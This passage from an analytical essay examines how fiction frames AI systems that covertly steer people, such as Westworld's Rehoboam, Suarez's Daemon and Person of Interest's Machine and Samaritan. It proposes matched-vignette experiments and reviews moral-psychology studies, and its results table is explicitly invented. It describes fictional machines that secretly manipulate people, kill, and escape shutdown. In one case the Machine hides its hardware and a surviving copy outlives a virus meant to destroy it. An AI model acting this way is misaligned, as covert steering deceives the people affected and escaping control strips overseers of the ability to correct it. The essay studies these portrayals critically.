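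Several of the Daemon's opponents also change sides, including Sebeck and Jon Ross, a hacker who had helped Philips hunt it and who joins the darknet to make it a force for good. Security Boulevard's reviewer says that the converts find the new order far better than the old one and realise that there is no going back. Only the first reason is a judgment about the Daemon, since people could give the second for siding with a conqueror.

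The members' votes, the open ratings, Loki's demotion and the working farms are changes in how the Daemon governs and in what people get from it. Someone who condemned the Daemon in the first book and accepted it in the second because of these changes would be applying the same standard to different conduct.

The reversal is therefore not a clean test of what sways an audience, because Suarez changes the enemy, the beneficiaries, the investigators and the Daemon's own behavior all in one book. A reader who comes to favor the Daemon could be responding to the votes or to the wood chipper. People who disliked the first book are also less likely to finish the second, so the sequel's readers are a self-selected group. About 83% of the roughly 31,000 Goodreads ratings for *Freedom™* are four or five stars, but readers can enjoy the book without wanting to live under the Daemon.

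### A reviewer who came round and some who did not

Carson gives the fullest account of changing his mind about Sobol. He writes that the early killings naturally lead readers to see Sobol as a sociopath, a sort of James Bond villain. As Sobol's motives become clearer, though, Carson finds that the plan "no longer seems quite so crazy". The sabotage turns out to have been cover for building the darknet, which was meant to survive the collapse of global capitalism. Carson comes to see the Daemon as a midwife for the new society, and quotes a character who says Sobol was willing to be "our villain" to force a necessary change.

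Carson came to the novels more sympathetic to their ideas than most readers. He was writing for people who followed the debates about local manufacturing and resilient communities, and he opens by saying that writers on those subjects were already promoting the principles of Suarez's new society. He also reports without objection the avatar's claim that billions would have died if the Daemon had not taken over. Like Rehoboam's forecast of extinction, that claim comes from the side that uses it to justify its conduct.

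Other reviewers of the sequel still saw coercion. Bookreporter's review of *Freedom™* compares the premise to George Orwell's Big Brother and calls it nightmarish. Hickerson (2010) describes a "scary but all too possible" near future in which a computer program can apparently take over the world. Both reviewers were recommending a thriller, which gave them a reason to emphasize what is frightening about it. Penguin Random House's blurb puts the Daemon "in absolute control" but also makes heroes of the people who protect the order it has created.

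The A.V. Club's review of the sequel, *Daniel Suarez*, calls the book a liberal utopian fantasy with killer motorcycles. The critic adds that the book seems to be purely an attack on corporations until Suarez suggests that people with too much power can appear anywhere and hurt anyone. Loki is the obvious example. Giguère quotes Loki assuring Philips that members do not obey the Daemon like automatons, and that the darknet is "just a reflection of the people in it". Loki is an unreliable source for that claim, since he is the member the others later have to restrain.

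Even *From Parasite to Symbiont*, which warmly favours the Daemon, concedes that the system "withdraws subjectivity from those who fail to comply". The study describes freedom in the novels as something people earn by taking part and adapting, and treats this as an advance on freedom as a fixed right. The two might feel much the same to a member in good standing, but someone who wants nothing to do with the system would lose the protection that a fixed right gives.

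Suarez is more cautious than his admirers. He told Techland that he opposes "unanswerable concentrations of power" in government, business or religion, that a utopia can quickly become a dystopia, and that his novels are not a how-to manual. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) treats his uncertainty as the great strength of *Freedom™*. Its reviewer wonders whether the new order would free people from a system that is crushing them or turn them into "peripherals in a vast computing grid", and expects most readers to finish the book undecided.

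## Separating the events from the way they are told

Between his two novels, Daniel Suarez changed both what the Daemon does and how readers see it. To tell such changes apart, we can sort a story's details into two groups. A cue in the events is something that happens in the story and affects whether the steering is right, such as a killing or a way out. A cue in the telling is part of the presentation, such as the music or the point of view, and doesn't change the events.

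A detail belongs to the events, rather than the way they are told, if it would appear in a chronology of the story written with names and dates but no adjectives. A chronology of Eagle Eye would include ARIIA dropping a power line on Ranim Khalid, but not the sound of ARIIA's voice.

### What the clerk keeps and leaves out

Killings and threats are the easiest events to spot, and they can draw attention away from less obvious events that determine whether people can leave, what they know, who can stop the machine and who gains. A story can change any of these in half a sentence, which may change the right verdict on the machine's rule.

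The clerk leaves out the choice of focal character, the person the audience stays closest to, and the details that make a steered person more than an entry in a file. Villafranca and Caleb both have names, but only Caleb has a face and a remembered childhood. The machine's own voice and any glimpse of an inner life behind it also matter.

Many fictional machines also have a human spokesman. Early in the third season of *Westworld*, before viewers know what Rehoboam has done to Caleb, Liam Dempsey Jr. tells Dolores that charting a course for every person would make the world better. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* notes that Liam has just collected an award for being the son of the man who "saved the world through algorithms". Serac later makes much the same argument, which is no worse coming from him but is harder to like because viewers have by then watched him threaten a president.

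The remaining cues in the telling are the music and setting, when the audience learns of the steering, and who has the last word.

Some details are easy to misclassify. Revealing the steering to the audience is part of the telling, but revealing it to the person being steered is an event, because she can then object or leave. A machine's feelings are part of the telling only if its purpose stays the same across versions. If it acts out of love in one version and for its owner's profit in another, the versions also differ in whom the steering serves.

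Other events in the story have little to do with whether the steering is right. For example, the clerk would record that someone is hunting the machine. Audiences tend to feel for the hunted, but being hunted doesn't excuse what the machine did earlier. A writer comparing two versions of the story should keep such events the same in both.

### Seeing through someone's eyes and taking their side

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette coined the term focalization in 1972 for the way a narrative selects and restricts what its audience learns. The article *Focalization* describes his three types. In zero focalization, the narrator tells more than any character knows. In internal focalization, the narrator tells only what a particular character knows. In external focalization, the narrator tells less than the character knows and gives no view of anyone's thoughts.

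Genette also distinguished who sees from who speaks. At the start of Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, the adult Pip tells the story in elaborate, ironic language, but the thoughts are mostly those of the small boy he was, looking at his family's graves. The *Westworld* episode "Genre" separates the two differently, by playing Serac's voice over pictures of his victims.

A reader can know as much as a character without seeing things as she does. Suppose a novel opens by naming a woman, her husband and the town where she has lived for years. She already knows all of this, but the opening is not from her point of view because it does not present events as she perceives and judges them. A writer should therefore check both how much the reader knows and whose judgments the account reflects.

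Covert steering is hard to show from the victim's side because the victim does not know about it. A story limited to what Caleb knew before he met Dolores would be about a man who cannot find a decent job, and Rehoboam would hardly appear in it. The writer must either give the audience knowledge that the victim lacks or let the victim find out, and that discovery is itself an event in the story. *Westworld* and *Eagle Eye* both let their victims find out, which is one reason why stories told from the victim's side usually differ from stories like Asimov's in what happens as well as in how it looks.

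Staying close to a character does not guarantee sympathy. In *Altered States*, the film scholar Murray Smith (1994) divides what is commonly called "identification" into three responses. Recognition means forming an idea of a character from what is on the screen, usually with the help of a human face and body. Alignment is the access a film gives to what a character does, knows and feels, which depends on whom the film follows and how much of their minds it shows. Allegiance means taking a character's side after judging what they do and value. *From Bad to Worse* (Grčki, 2025) calls Smith's theory the most prominent of its type.

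Smith's clearest example of alignment without allegiance is the horror film *Maniac*. The audience follows a murderer and learns what he thinks and feels, but his crimes are so repugnant that most viewers cannot side with him. Smith also warns against reading too much into shots from a character's point of view, because horror films often use them to hide who is looking.

Alignment can still affect allegiance, partly by controlling which events the audience learns about. In Alfred Hitchcock's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1956), a couple called the Draytons kidnap an American family's son. At first the film stays almost entirely with the boy's parents, and both kidnappers look like plain villains. Later it also follows the Draytons, and viewers discover that Mrs. Drayton is kind to the boy and full of guilt. A comparison of two versions of a story therefore needs readers of both to learn about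 the same events, as well as the same events happening in each.

Smith names a character's actions, visual imagery and music as especially strong influences on allegiance. The clerk would record only the actions.

Viewers partly copy the facial expressions they see and catch some of the feeling, even if they know little or nothing about the situation. Smith calls this affective mimicry. Most fictional computers have no face to copy, but a film-maker can still direct a good deal of feeling towards or away from a machine by showing the faces of its victims and spokesmen, while a novelist has to rely on description.

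Smith says that films create the conditions for a response but do not enforce it. Eder (2025), in *Affective Involvement with Characters*, describes feeling for characters as a shifting mixture of responses to what the audience perceives, the plot, the themes and the audience's own reflection. Audiences often care most about a flawed lead and hardly at all about his saintly friend, which is hard to explain if allegiance follows moral judgment.

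### The Machine and Samaritan

Before *Westworld*, Jonathan Nolan created *Person of Interest*, which ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. The series has two secret machines that watch everyone, and it presents one as a friend and the other as a tyrant. This makes it the closest thing to a natural comparison that television offers. The A.V. Club's *A new mind behind a familiar face as Westworld hits its stride* calls the predicting machine in *Westworld* "more or less a direct lift" from the earlier series.

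Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It analyzes phone calls, messages and camera footage to predict planned killings. The government acts on the terrorist plots but ignores ordinary murders as irrelevant, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA operative, to prevent them. Samaritan began as a competing government project. A private intelligence firm under John Greer, a former British spy, obtains it and activates it at the end of the third season.

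The two machines differ most clearly in their limits. For an ordinary murder, the Machine gives Finch and Reese only a Social Security number, and they have to work out whether that person is the victim or the killer and decide what to do. They make better use of a forecast than Rehoboam's clients do, because everyone involved hopes to prove it wrong. Samaritan has none of the restrictions that Finch built into the Machine. Its operators can point it at a chosen target, and it sets out to reshape society according to its own idea of what is good for people. When the two machines talk through human proxies, they disagree about whether humanity does better with free will or with firm guidance.

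On consent they are nearly equal. Nobody agreed to be watched by either, and the public has heard of neither.

Samaritan and the Machine differ in their approach to killing, but the difference is not absolute. Samaritan kills people because it expects them to be disruptive. The Machine exists to save lives, but government assassins act on its warnings about terrorism, and Sameen Shaw was one of them before she joined Finch. In the third season, it also sends Finch's team the number of a congressman whose death would help keep Samaritan from going into operation. The team concludes that the Machine wants him dead and refuses to kill him. This is the best evidence in the series that people can say no to the Machine, but it doesn't show that the Machine would never ask them to kill.

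Both machines use people who do not fully understand what they are part of. Samaritan lets a senior official, known as Control, believe she is in charge when she is a figurehead. The Machine gives anonymous jobs to a con artist, Harper Rose. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* recalls that Finch and Reese blackmailed Lionel Fusco, a corrupt detective, into joining them, though that was their decision and not the Machine's. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an interview published during the fourth season, Nolan described both machines as "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans".

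The Machine does worst when judged by who can stop it. It secretly had its hardware moved to an unknown location so that nobody could interfere with it. In the final season Finch obtains a virus that can destroy both the Machine and Samaritan, along with much of the world's computing. The virus destroys Samaritan, but a copy of the Machine survives on a satellite and goes back to work. By Philip Pettit's standard, everyone in the series lives under a master from the first episode to the last.

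The series makes this easy to overlook. Viewers spend their time with Finch's team, whom Samaritan is trying to kill. Most episodes also introduce someone the Machine has flagged, often a person it can save, so viewers get to know the people it helps. When Samaritan stops crime for a whole day, it must spare many people, but no episode is about any of them.

The machines also speak through very different people. The Machine first speaks for itself in the third season, through a hacker called Root, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*. Samaritan speaks through a young boy, which is unsettling whatever he says. The Machine's maker, Finch, is worried, while Samaritan's chief advocate, Greer, is arrogant. Ramin Djawadi, who also wrote the music for *Westworld*, gave Root her own theme, which he discusses in interviews listed on Television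 Academy Foundation's *Jonathan Nolan*.

Every episode of *Person of Interest* opens with the warning "You are being watched," as Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* notes, so viewers have accepted the surveillance before they have any reason to resent it. The familiar setting also helps. Nolan told io9 that great dystopias such as George Orwell's *1984* can keep an audience at a distance because their worlds feel strange, and that he wanted a recognisable, present-day New York.

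Screen time matters too. Smith opens his article with two teenagers talking about the demons in *Hellraiser*, who seem awful at first but gain some sympathy as they spend more time on screen. *Person of Interest* ran for 103 episodes, while Rehoboam had eight. The Machine never stops watching everyone, but Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) describes it as sinister at first, then vulnerable, sympathetic and even heroic. By the end of the fourth season, what is left of the Machine fits in a briefcase. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan compares this remnant to a strand of DNA that the team must grow back into the Machine, and wonders whether it will be the same.

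In the finale of *Person of Interest*, Reese dies holding off Samaritan's agents so that the team can destroy Samaritan's last copy. TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* describes how the new copy of the Machine then starts up, a phone rings, and Shaw answers it. Before the original Machine shut down, it had shown Finch a prediction of how the world and his friends would have fared without it. Like Rehoboam's forecast of extinction, this prediction favours the machine that made it, but the show presents the Machine as a dying friend.

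Nolan openly favored the Machine, telling Gizmodo that nobody could argue it is not benevolent, since "it's saving people". That answers the question about results but not the others, because a kind master may save lives too. His co-producer Greg Plageman told io9 that they had deliberately made one moral machine and one that might not be.

Ornelas (2024), in *Science vs. Fiction*, reports that Nolan later said at the Sundance Film Festival that he is not frightened of robots but of people "misusing or being misled by these technologies". He also expected AI's manipulation of public feeling on social media to be a disaster. He told Semafor that when he began writing the film *Interstellar* in 2006, the treacherous onboard computer had become a cliché, so he wrote loyal, brave machines to create "a different emotional relationship" with the audience. That choice concerned how the story is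 told as much as its plot, and he made it well before he wrote Rehoboam.

Samaritan deserves a harsher verdict than the Machine because it kills people for what they might do and leaves much less to human judgment. But those differences don't justify the Machine's secrecy or its escape from control, which most viewers forgive because they like the characters who work with it.

### Six machines compared

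The table sets the six machines against both kinds of cue. The first five rows cover events and the other seven cover the telling.

| Cue | Rehoboam | ARIIA | The Daemon | Asimov's Machines | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing or threats | Disguised killings; cold storage | Both, throughout | Both, in both books | Neither; ruined careers | Assassins use its warnings | Kills people it expects to disrupt |
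| Way out | None | None | None for many; members join by choice | None | Its team can refuse; the public cannot | None for its opponents |
| Someone able to stop it | Nobody, until Caleb erases it | Investigators, by wrecking it | Nobody; later, members can redirect it | Nobody | Finch, but a copy survives | Finch's team, with a virus |
| Disclosure to the steered | None, until Dolores sends out the files | They know of the orders, not the purpose | Members know a lot; the public believes in a hoax | The Machines are public; the steering is secret | Only a few know | Only a few know |
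| Who benefits | Humanity, says Serac | The people, it says | Humanity, says Sobol; later, its members | Humanity, at a few men's expense | People in danger of murder | Society, by its own standard |
| Focal character | Caleb and Dolores | Jerry and Rachel | Sebeck, among others | Byerley and Calvin | Finch and Reese | The team it hunts |
| Steered person's name and face | Caleb's | Jerry's and Rachel's | Sebeck's; later, Fossen's | Names only | Someone new most weeks | Mostly its enemies' |
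| Voice and inner life | A whisper in an earpiece | A woman's voice giving orders | Recordings of a dead man | A refusal to explain | Speaks through Root; seems to care | Speaks through a boy; wants control |
| Human spokesman | Liam Dempsey Jr., then Serac | None | Sobol, on video | Calvin | Finch and Root | Greer |
| When the audience learns | Early; the worst comes late | Well into the chase | Early; the reasons come late | At the end | In the opening narration | As it comes into operation |
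| Music and setting | Djawadi's score; a future city | Thriller chases | Sieges, then farms | A talk by the fire | Djawadi's score; New York now | Djawadi's score; New York now |
| Last word | Caleb, who erases it | Callister, who warns against another | Sebeck, who accepts it | Calvin, who is content | The Machine, back at work | Its enemies |

Asimov's Machines, the Machine and the Daemon of the second novel win some approval by the end of their stories. They are no easier to stop than the other three, and all six keep most people from knowing what they do. Killing does not separate the approved machines from the condemned ones either, because the Daemon has killed thousands. The last row matches the verdicts perfectly, but this is unsurprising because giving someone the last word is one of the main ways a writer delivers a verdict. Finding out what sways an audience requires keeping the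 events the same while changing how they are told.

### The same act told twice

A matched pair is two versions of a story that differ only in one chosen respect. The two versions below tell the same events differently. In both, a county's job-placement system steers a nurse, but the first presents the steering as care and the second as domination. Bold type marks each changed phrase.

> **The placement system had watched over a nurse** through fourteen months without a drink. On Monday she applied for the night post at St Anne's Hospital. The system estimated a 70% chance that night work would start her drinking again. **It decided, with some regret, that nights were not for her.** To keep her sober, it **slipped** her application out of the queue before anyone had read it and sent her name to a day clinic, which hired her on Friday. It told nobody what it had done. She assumed the hospital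 had turned her down and wondered what was wrong with her. On her first morning she hung up her coat in a **sunny** corridor. The system had gone on to **help** someone else.

> **Marta Lind had lived under the placement system's watch** through fourteen months without a drink. On Monday she applied for the night post at St Anne's Hospital. The system estimated a 70% chance that night work would start her drinking again. **It classed her as unfit for nights.** To keep her sober, it **pulled** her application out of the queue before anyone had read it and sent her name to a day clinic, which hired her on Friday. It told nobody what it had done. She supposed the hospital had turned her down and wondered what was wrong with her. The system had gone on to **process** someone else. On her first morning she hung up her coat in a **silent** corridor.

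The new opening names the nurse and mentions her before the system. The fourth sentence omits the system's regret but keeps its decision, and both versions state the system's purpose in the same four words. "Slipped" and "pulled" describe the same action, as do "help" and "process". The last two sentences are swapped, so the first version ends with the system and the second with Marta. A corridor can be sunny and silent on the same morning, but if it had been sunny in one version and dark in the other, the clerk might have had to note a trivial difference.

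The system overrode the nurse's choice for her own good. She could not object because she did not know, and nobody else could object for her. The system could have shown her the forecast and let her decide. Readers may disagree about whether her sobriety justified what the system did, but each reader's judgment should be the same for both versions.

We can now add one event by inserting this sentence after the first sentence of each version: "In January she had asked it to keep her out of night work, without telling her, until she cancelled the request." The system is now following her instructions, much as Odysseus's crew did when they left him tied to the mast. She still wonders what is wrong with her, but she accepted some risk of that when she asked not to know. The verdict on the act should now be far more favorable, even in the version with the silent corridor.

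The verdict on the system may not improve as much, because if it could have removed her application without being asked, it still has that power over her and everyone else in the county.

There are now four short texts. Someone who judges by the events will change their mind when the request appears, but not when the corridor goes quiet.

### Mistakes that spoil a pair

Most mistakes come from wanting the two versions to feel different, which tempts a writer to add facts.

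- A threat gets into one version only. "If she tried again, it would be ready" sounds like atmosphere, but it tells the reader that the nurse has no way out.
- Consent gets into the other. "The nurse had always trusted the system with her future" suggests that she knew about it and agreed.
- A verb brings an event with it. "Assigned her to a day clinic" would suit the darker version, but it implies that neither she nor the clinic had a choice.
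- One version has a better outcome. If the nurse comes to love the clinic in the kind version, readers who prefer that version may simply be glad for her.
- The narrator vouches for the forecast in one version, writing that night work would have started her drinking again. In the other, the 70% remains the system's own estimate.
- Only the victim's version mentions the harm. The nurse's doubts about herself are a cost of the steering, so they belong in both.
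- The narrator gives the answer away with a word like "tyrant" or "guardian", and the reader has nothing left to judge.

The two passages about the nurse differ in more than one way, so comparing them can show whether the overall way the story is told sways a reader, but not whether her name or the system's regret made the difference. To find that out, a writer would need more versions, each with a single change.

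Writers are bad at catching these slips in their own work because they know what they meant. A better check is to give each version to a different person, ask both to write the clerk's chronology, and compare the two lists line by line.

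## Testing which cues move readers

A researcher could easily turn the two passages about the nurse into an experiment by giving each to a different group of readers and comparing whether they think the placement system wronged her. Nobody appears to have published such a study using *Westworld*, *Eagle Eye* or Daniel Suarez's novels. Psychologists have tested several of the cues one at a time, but mostly in short invented cases about surgeons, missile strikes and cafeterias.

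In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign each person to one version of a case and compare the groups' average ratings. They often express the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

### Sharing a character's thoughts and liking the character

In some experiments on point of view, readers who are shown a sympathetic character's thoughts credit that character with better motives. In others, changing the narrator or the perspective makes no detectable difference to readers' moral judgments.

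Changing a story's "point of view" can mean several things. Knut Hamsun's novel *Hunger* is narrated by a struggling writer who behaves erratically and may be unreliable. In one experiment, van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues gave some readers its first chapter in the first person and others a third-person version still limited to what the writer perceives. In Gérard Genette's terms, this changes who speaks but not who sees. Retelling "The Evitable Conflict" from Villafranca's side would be a much bigger change, because readers would see the canal cave in and hear him protest. We can't predict how they would respond to that from an experiment that swaps "he" for "I".

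Point of view is supposed to matter partly because it makes audiences like a character. Media psychologist Dolf Zillmann's affective disposition theory holds that people's enjoyment of drama depends on their feelings about the characters. *The dynamics of moral judgment and emotional disposition regarding characters* (Ellinghaus, 2012) explains that, in the original theory, viewers always judge a character morally before they come to like or dislike it. On this account, viewers see ARIIA kill people, disapprove, and therefore dislike it.

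In *Expanding disposition theory* (2004), Arthur Raney proposed that the order can be reversed. Audiences may bond with a character in other ways, such as by recognising a familiar type of hero, and then defend that bond so they can enjoy the story. This would help explain why viewers who like Harold Finch's team forgive the Machine so much.

The two accounts differ on how much the way a story is told can change the audience's judgment of a machine. If the audience judges the machine's acts before coming to like it, a writer can win sympathy for it mainly by choosing which acts to show. A warm voice or a lovable spokesman may soften the audience's judgment even of acts it has seen in full, if liking can come first.

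*The Role of Moral Disengagement* offers some evidence for Raney's side, from an online questionnaire with 312 respondents. Moral disengagement means finding excuses for conduct one would normally condemn. Such excuses helped to explain why respondents who liked a character more also enjoyed the story more. People made excuses about as much for real stories as for fictional ones, so judgments of invented characters may have something in common with judgments of real people. But a questionnaire cannot show whether the liking or the excuses came first, and some respondents may have liked the character because they already thought the conduct excusable.

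### How a good ending changes the verdict

The evidence that endings sway people is much stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician goes ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version of the case while the man dies in the other.

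The students knew the same odds as the physician, so the result was no evidence of whether the decision was sound. Across all the matched cases, they still rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Readers rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a very large effect (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success, though a group that small gives only a rough estimate.

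When the operation failed, people thought worse of the decision if the physician had made it rather than the patient, but when it succeeded, they rated the two decisions almost identically. The good result seems to have hidden any objection to one person deciding for another. The case leaves out whether the patient agreed with his physician, so it is not a clean test of paternalism. A hidden guardian in a story could still benefit in the same way, because readers may never ask why the nurse had no say if she stays sober and loves the clinic.

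An outcome is a cue in the events, though it can't affect whether a decision was reasonable when someone made it. If the president's strike in *Eagle Eye* had killed a terrorist instead of funeral guests, many viewers would probably think better of his order, even though the odds were the same when he gave it.

This is harder to apply to fiction, because stories seldom state the odds. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the person judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew. A reader who sees a machine's forecasts repeatedly come true therefore has some reason to think it forecasts well, at least inside the story.

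### Whether people object to hidden influence

Surveys suggest that people are fairly relaxed about nudges that have just been explained to them. *Do Europeans like nudges?* cites a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which strong majorities of both nationalities supported a wide variety of nudges. These answers may not show how people would react to nudges that are hidden from them.

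Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether it matters how a nudge works. Their 2,775 respondents, from the United States and Canada, imagined choosing between two employers or, in one scenario, two credit card companies. Only one of the two had a programme to help people make better decisions. In the eating scenario, some respondents read that the cafeteria displayed the nutritional content of all its food, which works on conscious reasoning. Others read that it had moved crisps and sweets to less convenient places, which works mostly without people noticing. Respondents rated how much the programme would make them favour that employer.

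They preferred the conscious kind of help in four of the five scenarios (eating, shopping, exercise and investing), but not for productivity at work. This count leaves out everyone who misread the nudge, including the half of the covert group who thought the influence was more conscious than subconscious. When Felsen and colleagues included everyone, the preference remained for shopping, exercise and investing but disappeared for eating.

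In all five scenarios, people who expected their decisions under the programme to be authentically their own were also more willing to choose it. This fits the idea that people care about acting for their own reasons. It doesn't show that losing authenticity made them reject a programme, since people who liked a programme for another reason might have described it more favourably.

The experiment is relevant to what steered people know, but it covers only the mildest cases. Even respondents in the covert group had read about the programme and could pick the other employer, whereas Caleb in *Westworld* has neither advantage. People may mildly dislike well-disclosed subconscious nudges and very strongly dislike secret ones, so we can't infer the second reaction from the first.

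### Who stands behind the steering

In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (2017), the researchers David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers found that people's opinions of a nudge depend heavily on the example used to illustrate it. In the first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges. Each description came with a randomly chosen example of the nudge serving either a liberal or a conservative goal. For instance, the nudge of telling people how others in their situation behave might be illustrated by encouraging poor people to claim food assistance, or by encouraging rich people to claim tax breaks.

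The researchers told participants to set the example aside and judge the technique in general, but the example's politics still affected their ratings. "Very liberal" participants rated nudges more favorably when the examples were liberal, by an estimated 0.62 standard deviations. "Very conservative" participants favored nudges with conservative examples by 0.26. The ratings covered how ethical, coercive and manipulative each nudge was, so political sympathy affected even whether participants saw a nudge as manipulative.

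The second experiment comes closer to changing only how the policy is described. Participants read about a real law that encouraged companies to enrol employees automatically in pension plans while letting them opt out. Some of the 355 participants were told that George W. Bush's administration had enforced it, and others that Barack Obama's had. Both statements were true. The estimated bias was 0.51 standard deviations for very liberal participants and 0.60 for very conservative ones, but the statistical evidence was borderline. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found the bias among 107 senior state and local officials, and a similar pattern among 48 mayors, where the evidence was even weaker. The first two experiments also included groups who were given no example or sponsor, and in those groups the political differences disappeared.

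Participants' principles also had some influence. Those who generally opposed government intervention liked nudges less when they were given no example. When there was an example, opinions of its goal predicted ratings about three times as strongly as opinions of government did. *American attitudes toward nudges* cautions that the lack of a political divide over unlabelled nudges may depend on which nudges the researchers picked.

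Suarez's readers may respond similarly. A researcher could rewrite the scene of the vanishing lawsuit so that the darknet helps the seed company instead of the farmer. If readers who had cheered the original called the new version tyranny, they would be objecting to who benefits rather than to secret power over the courts.

### The same decision by a person or a machine

At least one critic turned against Serac and the AI Rehoboam after learning that Serac takes orders from it, although this changed nothing the two had done. Experiments suggest that this reaction is common.

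*People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes a drone that spots a man resembling a known terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Depending on the version, either a Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. The missile misses the man and kills four children. People rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The colonel averaged 2.97 and the computer 1.69 (*d* = 1.26).

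The two versions described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as completely lacking compassion, so they differed in more than who made the decision. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the experiment without those descriptions, and the gap barely shrank (*d* = 1.03). Participants also rated the computer poorly in a case closer to Rehoboam's work, deciding which prisoners to release on parole, where it averaged 1.80 against 3.42 for a committee.

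People might simply have expected the computer to make worse decisions. To check, the two psychologists varied both who made the decision and how the strike turned out, giving four versions. When the strike succeeded, the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Success improved the ratings of both decision-makers, but the computer was still rated far below the colonel. The gap did not differ reliably between success and failure.

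One of their experiments tested the effect of how a machine presents itself, which matters a great deal in *Eagle Eye*. In it, 240 people heard a medical computer speak before it decided whether a child should have a risky operation. For half of them the computer used an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions, and for the rest it used a flat voice and described itself as having none. People who heard the expressive version were slightly more convinced that the computer could feel, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a feeling machine seemed both more trustworthy and more unsettling, and the two effects cancelled out. A film can spend two hours building up a machine's personality, which may work better than a short recording.

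Giving people control made more difference. When asked who should decide about the operation, 4 out of 100 people chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. ARIIA begins as the kind of adviser most people would accept, and the film condemns it for taking over.

In some experimental cases, people judge machines and humans about equally. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave dozens of cases to 5,904 people in the United States, with 150 to 200 in each group. In one, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can save half the people for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the decision-maker took the safe option, people saw almost no moral difference between the two. When the gamble failed, they judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician.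 They also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded.

In cases about unfair hiring, admissions and promotion, by contrast, people judged humans more harshly than machines. This suggests that some viewers might blame the employers who turn Caleb away more than the system that advises them. In the surveillance cases, people objected more to a machine than to a human monitoring school attendance, but in an airport terminal they objected more to a human observer.

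Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, and judge humans by both harm and intention. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) connects this with an earlier experiment in which people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. When Hidalgo's team repeated that experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight effect in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

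If people give outcomes more weight when they judge machines, a good outcome should improve their view of a machine more than their view of a person. The missile experiment found no clear sign of this. However, Bigman and Gray asked who should be allowed to decide, while Hidalgo and colleagues asked about the act itself, and someone can think a machine did well and still not want it in charge.

The purpose of a machine's disobedience may also matter. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, a paper by Laakasuo suggests that people may find disobedience more acceptable from a robot than from a human when it defends a patient's autonomy. ARIIA disobeys to take a choice away from people, so this result gives little reason to expect readers to accept its disobedience.

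The participants in these experiments read short stories about machines, which makes the results more applicable to fiction. But none of the machines hid what it was doing. The experiments are also several years old, and people who now use chatbots every day may judge machines differently.

### Crossing the events with the telling

None of this shows whether readers of a story about covert steering respond more to what the machine does or to how the author presents it. The experiments use different cases, questions and scales, so nobody can rank the cues by comparing their results. A single experiment that varies both the events and the telling could show which affects readers more.

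The nurse story needs only one addition, a new second sentence. In two versions it reads, "She knew that she could leave the system at any time and apply to hospitals directly." In the other two it reads, "She knew that she could not leave the system or apply to hospitals directly." The nurse knows the same amount in both cases, so only her ability to leave changes. Each sentence appears once in the kind, or guardian, telling and once in the dark, or tyrant, telling. Everything else stays the same.

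Each reader sees one of four versions, chosen at random, and answers yes or no to "Is the system dominating the nurse?" Some readers will take "dominating" to mean cruelty and others unchecked power, but random assignment spreads both groups roughly evenly across the versions. A second question, about whether the system acted acceptably, would identify readers who see domination and approve of it.

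The percentages below are invented to show how the analysis works.

| Readers who answer yes | Guardian telling | Tyrant telling |
|---|---|---|
| Exit open | 40% | 60% |
| Exit closed | 70% | 80% |

Write *p* for each percentage, with O or C for an open or closed exit and G or T for the guardian or tyrant telling. The effect of the events is the average change when the exit closes:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CG} - p_{OG}) + (p_{CT} - p_{OT})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 + 20) = 25 \text{ points}$$

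The effect of the telling is the average change when the story turns dark:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{OT} - p_{OG}) + (p_{CT} - p_{CG})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 10) = 15 \text{ points}$$

The interaction measures whether the telling has a different effect when the exit is closed:

$$I = (p_{CT} - p_{CG}) - (p_{OT} - p_{OG}) = 10 - 20 = -10 \text{ points}$$

In this invented case, whether the nurse can leave affects readers more than how darkly the story is told, and tone matters most when she can leave. Style may sway readers mainly when the facts leave room for doubt. Another possible explanation is that when she can't leave, 70% of readers already object to the kind version, so fewer readers could be swayed by the dark one.

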